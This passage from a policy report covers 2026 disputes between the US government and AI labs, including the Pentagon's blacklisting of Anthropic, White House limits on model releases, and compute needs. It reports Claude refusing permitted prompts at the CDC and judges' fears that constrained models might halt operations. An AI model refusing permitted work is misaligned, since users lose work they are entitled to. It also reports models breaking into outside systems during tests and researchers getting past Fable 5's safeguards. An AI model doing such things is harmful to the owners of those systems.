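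Hegseth's ban on contractors had the widest reach and the weakest legal basis. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it. The ban still hurt Anthropic. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The lawyers also read the designation under the 2010 law much more narrowly than Hegseth's post suggested. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software that goes into national-security systems. Contractors still had reason to be cautious because official instructions could change quickly. For example, the Air Force reversed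 a July 2026 letter to its contractors within a month.

### Designation as a supply-chain risk

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress passed one of them in 2010 because global supply chains had left military computer systems open to attack. Before using that law, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the department's under secretary for intelligence.

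The 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, applies to other agencies too. It covers the risk that a supplier may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, even if the supplier is not an adversary. A company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review its exclusion, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and on March 9 it did so in Washington and California.

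Michael explained the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

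### Why two courts disagreed

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and the designation under the 2010 law, and on August 27 she ruled against all three. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the D.C. Circuit had recently required advance notice even for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. She also held that the 2010 law concerns covert sabotage and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms.

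Much of her reasoning was about whether officials believed their own warnings. Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and the military and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". Michael had also prepared the risk assessment himself while negotiating with the company, although the rules assigned it to the intelligence under secretary. Within weeks, agencies including the NSA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

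Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies to stop using Claude, finding that the company had not made its case.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the Pentagon. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation 2–1. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters'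 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she thought the law's history showed a concern with hostile states, which are very different from a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

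The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and "otherwise manipulate" is broader than sabotage by an adversary. But the wording cannot explain their disagreement about retaliation, where the D.C. majority accepted more of the Pentagon's account.

A model can refuse a request because of how its maker trained it, so Katsas's worry does not depend on a remote off switch. Such refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. The Pentagon's tests should catch many of these, but probably not all. The risk of refusals is a sound reason to be careful about relying on Claude, but there is much less evidence that Anthropic would sabotage it.

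On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain its old business. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and Michael expected to move the rest by the end of that month.

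### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's basic argument is that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it.

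Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions, but argued that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong, especially when it knows the product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The law may also be a poor guide to new technology. For example, lawmakers who wrote old surveillance laws assumed that people would have to read what the government collected, which limited how much it could use, and AI removes much of that limit.

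The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a poor one for stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work, because that ban gives commanders no more control of their tools. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic's position was weakest on exceptions, because no commander could accept having to phone a supplier during an operation.

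A supplier's refusal also matters more when the buyer has few alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's limits did little to restrict the military, and the claim that the company held a veto is hard to defend.

### How OpenAI, Google and xAI responded

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. It said that it shared Anthropic's concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that its agreement reflected them while allowing lawful uses. OpenAI would also rely on a "safety layer" of technical protections. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. Amodei was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a direct competitor that had just taken Anthropic's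 place.

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google and xAI later supplied models for classified work without a public fight over terms. By May 2026, when the Pentagon reached agreements for its classified networks, Anthropic was isolated among the leading labs.

Many people in the industry still took Anthropic's side. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. So did technology trade associations, former military service secretaries and 149 former judges. The court's docket lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, by Thayer. The number of briefs suggests that many companies and former officials feared the precedent, though it is weak evidence of who is right on the law.

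OpenAI's deal suggests that the Pentagon could tolerate some safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may have been more about who had the final say over the two forbidden uses than about the uses themselves, which officials said they had no plans to pursue unlawfully.

### Faster deployment and stronger models

Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence that the government pressed labs to supply models with fewer limits. He gave the company three days to settle a question the two sides had been discussing for months. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, added to the pressure by barring unapproved changes to military models. This makes it harder for a lab to tighten a model's safeguards after delivery, even if the lab discovers a new danger.

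The case is much weaker evidence that the government pushed labs to train stronger models. Nothing in Judge Lin's account suggests that officials asked Anthropic to build a more capable model or finish one sooner. They wanted fewer restrictions on models that already existed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had begun to use frontier models tuned for military work, but tuning mainly adapts an existing model to a customer's needs.

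Government contracts may indirectly encourage labs to build stronger models, since the best model has the best chance of winning the next contract. But this is a small part of the labs' motivation, because even the full $200 million of Anthropic's agreement is tiny compared with what the largest technology companies spend on AI. Commercial competition would push the labs to train better models even if the Pentagon bought nothing.

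The pressure also caused delays. The Pentagon spent months replacing a model that its secretary had praised, and contractors had to check which of their products contained Claude.

The punishment may also harm safety. In a brief to the California court, 38 people who work on AI warned that it would discourage professional debate about how the technology could cause a catastrophe. Trade associations feared that the government could treat their members the same way, without findings or a hearing. These predictions came from Anthropic's supporters, but a lab that thinks its model is unreliable in combat now has a reason to keep quiet about it.

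### Could Washington nationalize a lab?

Nationalization would mean the government taking ownership or full control of a lab. No current law clearly lets a president do this alone. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Congress could pass a law authorizing nationalization, but the government would then have to compensate the owners of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

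Some people still expect the government to take over the labs. Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essays that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because start-ups could not protect their model weights from foreign spies and should not control a technology of such military importance. Merging the labs under state control would also end the race among them, which could leave more time for safety work. Hegseth's complaint that company executives should not hold a veto over the armed forces could also become an argument for nationalization if the Pentagon came to depend on a single lab.

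There are strong practical objections to a government takeover. Deployed models do not improve on their own, so engineers have to train new ones to replace them. If the best researchers left after a takeover, the government would own a model that rivals might overtake within months. It would also lose the competition among suppliers that let the Pentagon replace Claude.

The political objection to nationalizing a lab is that it would put the most powerful AI under one president's direct control. Judge Lin found that this administration had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Anthropic could respond by suing and selling to other customers, but the managers of a state-owned lab would have neither option.

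Officials can get much of the control they want without owning a lab outright. In 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, in August, and a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president block certain company decisions. Similar arrangements with a lab could give officials a say over its sales, security or data center locations. The government can also use contracts to require background checks on staff, stricter protection of model weights and its approval for changes to a model, and it can use the Defense Production Act to put the military's orders first. Nationalization would become more tempting if one lab pulled far ahead of the others, because the Pentagon could no longer switch suppliers if that lab refused its demands.

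## How the White House came to influence which AI models are released, and to whom

In spring 2026, while the Pentagon was trying to get Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, other officials began to worry that the newest models could help hackers break into American systems. Over the next six months they delayed or limited several releases, citing national security. They relied mostly on letters and private requests, because the government has no general power to approve AI models before release.

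### How Mythos Preview changed the administration's approach

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

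Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix software flaws before attackers had a similar tool. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June. No official had ordered the restriction, so a private company was deciding which banks and agencies could check their systems first.

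Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in finance leaders to discuss the threat, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* By May the White House was considering safety reviews for new models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested licensing them much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. This was a sharp change for an administration that had criticised licensing under Biden. But Mythos was not the only cause. A source told Axios that officials had been planning Pentagon-led security tests of AI used in government before the model appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

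Officials disagreed about how fast to act. Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). On May 21 Trump was due to sign an executive order in front of leading technology executives, some of whom opposed the order. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). His aides then persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely.

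### The executive order of June 2

Trump signed the revised order on June 2. The main change was that labs would give the government access to a new model up to 30 days early. The draft had allowed 90 days, as Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* shows.

In the order, the White House told agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A lab can ask whether its model qualifies, let officials examine it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that get it next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer. The White House also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed.

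All of this is voluntary for the labs, and Trump ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* predicted little practical change, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, called the order a step in the right direction. But he told CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, that the government also needed the power to block dangerous releases. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to block a release.

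### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that passed most questions about cybersecurity to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to the trade publication Capacity.

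The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese lab. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could check it easily.

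Commerce did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely authority. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip shipments to particular Chinese buyers, but never to keep an AI model from all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

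Anthropic objected but complied. Co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to negotiate. On June 26, Lutnick let about 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and compute for government research. Lutnick had obtained commitments about future releases that the June order left voluntary, and he kept the right to reimpose the controls. A new filter blocked Amazon's technique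 more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company asked for a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It also warned that no company could make a model impossible to trick, so recalling a model over one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied that standard to every lab.

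### The request to OpenAI

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The company expected a wide release within weeks and said this kind of approval should not become the norm.

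In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models. The White House denied that it approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same dispute over the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The government reportedly had to approve these lists, even though it called participation voluntary. The reports and the government's account can both be true, because OpenAI had no legal duty to accept the government's request but had just seen the Commerce Department shut off a competitor's best models with a letter.

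### The August framework and the British testers

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary testing system, and on August 4 officials discussed an opt-in framework with the labs. The framework drew its authority from the order, so labs that took part could expect a review of up to 30 days, but they could decline without breaking any rule. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in June that both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted a standard process to replace model-by-model decisions.

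The system was opt-in, but the government could still make private requests. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI, the British testing body, until the US government had tested them. Anthropic appeared to comply, as it had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. An official said the government wanted to test the models first "because they're American companies" and to secure American systems before labs shared models with partners.

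The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in June, before launch, unless the Americans had finished their own review first. The request had no stated legal basis or time limit.

Holding a model back from AISI is harder to defend than holding it back from the public. AISI looks for ways around safeguards so that developers can fix the weaknesses, and it belongs to a close ally. The US government may have good reasons to test first, such as limiting how many people know about unfixed flaws in American systems. But if a lab releases a model before AISI has time to examine it, users get a less thoroughly tested product.

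### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. That summer, several labs had disclosed that their models broke into outside computer systems during tests.

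Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
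2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The outside audit and the board committee are the most valuable parts, because they could bring a problem to people who are not responsible for launching the product. But the accord creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers lets officials delay a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations.

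The accord has no target for how fast companies should build AI, but Trump spent much of the day promoting speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he promised that morning not to "stifle" the technology. After meeting the executives, he also backed more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Huang said that trust and innovation were not in conflict. That may be true when an audit runs alongside development, but it is less clear when an auditor finds a problem that takes months to fix and a competitor is about to release its next model.

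### Arguments over case-by-case approval

Many of the objections came from people who otherwise supported the president's AI policy. Sacks warned in June that Trump had chosen to win the race through innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). American labs could face limits on their pace that Chinese labs did not, and customers were already turning to cheaper Chinese models.

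Whether delaying an American model's release does much harm depends partly on how good Chinese models are at cyberattacks. Axios reported that two evaluations had found them level with the best American models. If so, withholding an American model would do little to protect anyone, because attackers could use a Chinese one. But the joint US and UK test in July found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models. On that evidence, reviewing a model for a few weeks gives defenders useful time and uses up only a small part of the American lead.

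Another complaint is that approval without published rules favours companies with political connections. Anthropic could send a co-founder to see the commerce secretary, which a start-up probably could not do. The choice of partners also affects competition, since a bank with early access can repair its systems before a competitor can. The White House's June order mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need access to these models, but they are unlikely to have lobbyists who can help them get it.

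There is less evidence that officials deliberately favoured one lab. Some observers suspected that Commerce had singled out Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this less likely, although OpenAI never received a formal order. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

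Supporters of review reply that a model like Mythos could do great damage if attackers got it before defenders had prepared. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for this reason. OpenAI answered that a restricted release also keeps the model from many people who defend important systems. Both points are sound, and they support giving a broad group of defenders the model first, for a short period. But they do not justify leaving the length of that period or the membership of the group to private negotiation.

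### Whether the effect was to speed up or slow down

| Step in 2026 | Who decided | Authority | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Its own choice | Nine weeks until Fable 5, the first public model of its class |
| Executive order, June 2 | Trump | Presidential order, voluntary for labs | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Commerce Department | Probably the 2018 export control law | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days before the first approval for Mythos 5 |
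| GPT-5.6, late June | White House asked, OpenAI agreed | None stated | OpenAI expected a few weeks |
| Opt-in testing, August 4 | Agencies, in discussion with labs | June order | Up to 30 days for labs that take part |
| British testers, September | National cyber director's office asked, Anthropic appeared to agree | None stated | Until the US review ends |

The government delayed the release of a few very capable models by weeks. None of these measures limited how much compute a lab could use or how capable a model it could train. The June 12 order might have slowed research a little, since it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it lasted less than three weeks. By October 6, Anthropic was letting qualified security professionals apply for access to Mythos 5.1, its most capable cybersecurity model at the time.

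Investors do not seem to have been discouraged for long either. In June the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for AI companies, but by late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Officials slowed some releases, but the government kept pushing for military adoption and new data centers, so federal policy as a whole still favoured faster development.

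A delay of this kind can also make it harder to tell how capable the most advanced models are. If a lab keeps training while it waits for permission to release, its internal models move further ahead of the public ones. Officials with early access may know how large the gap is, but outside researchers and most of the people who would have to defend against such models do not.

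## What AI companies and agencies have asked for in electricity and computing power

While some officials were holding back new models in 2026, others were helping the labs get the electricity to train bigger ones. The labs had sought this help for well over a year, usually citing China. For example, Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI urged the group to expand gas, nuclear, renewable and geothermal power, and mentioned the threat China poses to national security. The intelligence agencies had too few modern chips on their classified networks to run the newest models, and by May 2026 the White House had approved a $9 billion request to buy more.

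### Anthropic's estimate of 50 gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts or more by 2028, based partly on the company's own plans. Anthropic expected to train a single model in a 2-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. A handful of American competitors would want sites of the same size, bringing the total for training to 20 to 25 gigawatts. Running the finished models for customers would take about as much power again, or more.

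Such forecasts have changed quickly. In 2023 one leading forecast put AI's worldwide power use at 19 gigawatts at most by 2028, and by 2025 the think tank RAND was projecting 117 gigawatts. Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagree. The 50 gigawatts are a "need" only if larger models keep getting better, and the figure could fall if labs found ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

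Anthropic based its proposals on a 2028 deadline. A gigawatt-scale data center takes up to two years to build, so a developer needed permits by 2026 to have one running in 2028. But a new power plant typically waits four to six years for a grid connection, and new power lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005.

Anthropic's main proposal was to build on federal land. The Pentagon and the Energy Department would lease sites for data centers near other federal land where developers could put power plants. This would avoid state and local zoning, which often blocks energy projects. Federal environmental review would still apply, but the government controls that process and can shorten it, for instance by studying the general effects of data centers before anyone picks a site. The Energy Department could also become a partner in power lines, which would let it approve them in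 place of state regulators. As a last resort, officials could require utilities to connect projects that are critical to national security. The company said the president could do all this without new laws.

Anthropic's security argument was that China was building much faster than the United States. Chinese regulators usually issue construction permits within three to six months, partly because their standards are laxer and many officials skirt environmental reviews. Anthropic did not want the United States to copy this, but warned that if the country did not build faster, it might have to let others build the infrastructure for AI.

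### How much 50 gigawatts is

Fifty gigawatts running for all 8,760 hours of a year would produce 438 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is about a tenth of what the United States generates and close to the roughly 485 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency says all the world's data centers used in 2025. Data centers do not always run at full power, so actual consumption would be lower. At 80 percent of capacity, it would be about 350 terawatt-hours.

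A recent Nvidia Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. On that assumption, a gigawatt runs 500,000 chips, and Anthropic's 5-gigawatt site would hold 2.5 million. The older H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts on the same basis, so a gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them, but each does less computing.

### OpenAI's request for 100 gigawatts a year

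On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), sent a more ambitious request to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity every year, about twice what the country had added in 2024. The target covers the whole economy and allows for the retirement of old power plants, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 50 gigawatts for AI alone.

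Lehane argued that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and treats electricity as the foundation of industrial strength. China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, a difference he called the "electron gap". OpenAI's blueprint *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published the previous month, gave the American share of global growth as 12 percent. This seems to be a slip, because 51 gigawatts is 12 percent of China's 429, not of the world total. OpenAI also said that China accounted for just over half of global growth, which would make the American share about 6 percent.

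In the letter, Lehane also called for Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. He asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and for a federal stockpile of copper, aluminium, rare earths and other materials. His requests on permits were much the same as Anthropic's. He also proposed letting large users connect before the local grid is upgraded, provided they cut their consumption when supply is tight, an arrangement Texas already has.

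OpenAI presented its own spending as its side of the deal. It had announced sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. It also estimated that its plans for the next five years would require a fifth of the country's existing skilled tradespeople, such as specialised electricians and mechanics. Permits and tax credits do little to relieve the shortage of these workers in the short run, because training new ones takes years.

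### What the government can do

| Tool | How it helps | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Shortens federal reviews of data centers, power plants and lines | Trump's order of July 2025 | States and counties still decide on most private land |
| Federal land | Avoids local zoning | The Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centers in July 2025 | Federal environmental review still applies |
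| Emergency energy powers | Keep old power plants running | Energy Department orders to coal and gas plants that were about to close | Each order lasts up to 90 days, and none adds new capacity |
| Grid connection rules | Let large users connect sooner | The Energy Department asked the federal energy regulator for standard rules in October 2025 | States regulate much of the local grid |
| Tax credits and loans | Make factories and power plants cheaper to finance | A $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft will buy | Taxpayers carry part of the risk |

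Trump's order came in the same month as Anthropic's proposals and matched several of them. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts (0.1 gigawatts) of new power (Mondaq, *Federal action to fuel data center boom*). The order directs agencies to use their existing powers to speed up permits. It also directs them to offer loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*). Anthropic probably had little to do with the timing, since Biden had already signed an order on data centers on federal land in January 2025. Trump revoked that order, including its climate and diversity conditions.

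Other parts of Trump's policy worked against the labs' requests. Buchanan and Collins (2025) complained in *The AI Grand Bargain*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that the administration had barely begun to carry out the permitting order, while the tax and spending law of July 2025 and other measures had gutted Biden's support for new energy, including vital transmission projects. Both worked in Biden's White House, and Ben Buchanan advises Anthropic, so they are not neutral. But Anthropic itself had told the government that solar power, batteries and geothermal plants might be the cheapest sources for the next few years, before advanced nuclear reactors are ready. If the administration wants electricity quickly, it has little reason to make those sources harder to build.

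### Why classified work needs its own computers

Most customers use a lab's models over the internet, from commercial data centers. An intelligence analyst cannot send secret material that way. Classified networks never connect to the public internet, so the agency or its supplier has to install the model's weights on machines inside the network. Those machines sit in separate buildings with stricter security, and a cloud company cannot quickly convert a commercial data center for classified work.

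The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper "superchips", each of which joins an ordinary processor to an AI chip. Scientists first used it for open research on subjects such as new materials and disease. In 2025 the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, and by August it was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Researchers from the three nuclear-weapons laboratories share the machine and can use the model to study how plutonium ages, for instance, without their data leaving the network.

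Few agencies had anything similar. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 H100 chips for classified work. Together they use about as much electricity as 30 American homes. Central Command's chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, contrasts this with the tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips that companies were installing in commercial data centers.

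Yusuf Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, wanted Congress to order secure data centers with computing power equal to at least 100,000 H100s, perhaps within 18 months. Private cloud companies would help build them and might share in the ownership or revenue. Such a site would need only about 140 megawatts, far less than the labs want for themselves, so electricity is a smaller obstacle than money and security.

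### The $9 billion for intelligence agencies

The New York Times revealed the agencies' secret request on May 22, 2026, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Officials said the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of power and special liquid cooling. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to build suitable data centers.

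Anthropic benefited from the shortage because its Mythos model could also run on older chips. For that reason, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the NSA keep using Mythos even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The contract being finalised in May left out the phrase "any lawful use" and ruled out using the model on Americans' data. Hegseth had tried to punish Anthropic for insisting on a similar limit. The spy agencies found the limit easier to accept because the law already restricts how they can collect information on Americans.

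The White House approved the request, but Congress still had to provide the money. In the meantime the administration moved $800 million from other programs to get computing power sooner. Even with full funding, the agencies would have had to wait for cloud companies such as Amazon to build the data centers.

The administration asked for $81.9 billion for the main intelligence budget for fiscal year 2027, but the spending is hard to trace because the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* leaves the details to a classified annex. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill in July with more investment in AI. Such a bill authorises spending, but Congress normally provides the money in a separate one. Trump's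 June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave officials 90 days to plan high-security computing facilities and a range for testing AI, but made these depend on funding from Congress as well.

OpenAI planned to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $9 billion would buy roughly 0.18 gigawatts, enough for about 90,000 Blackwell chips. The agencies would probably get fewer, since secure buildings cost more and some of the money may be for other things. Their computing power would still increase greatly, but the new capacity would use less than a twentieth of the power Anthropic wanted for a site to train one model in 2028.

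### OpenAI's case for "strategic compute"

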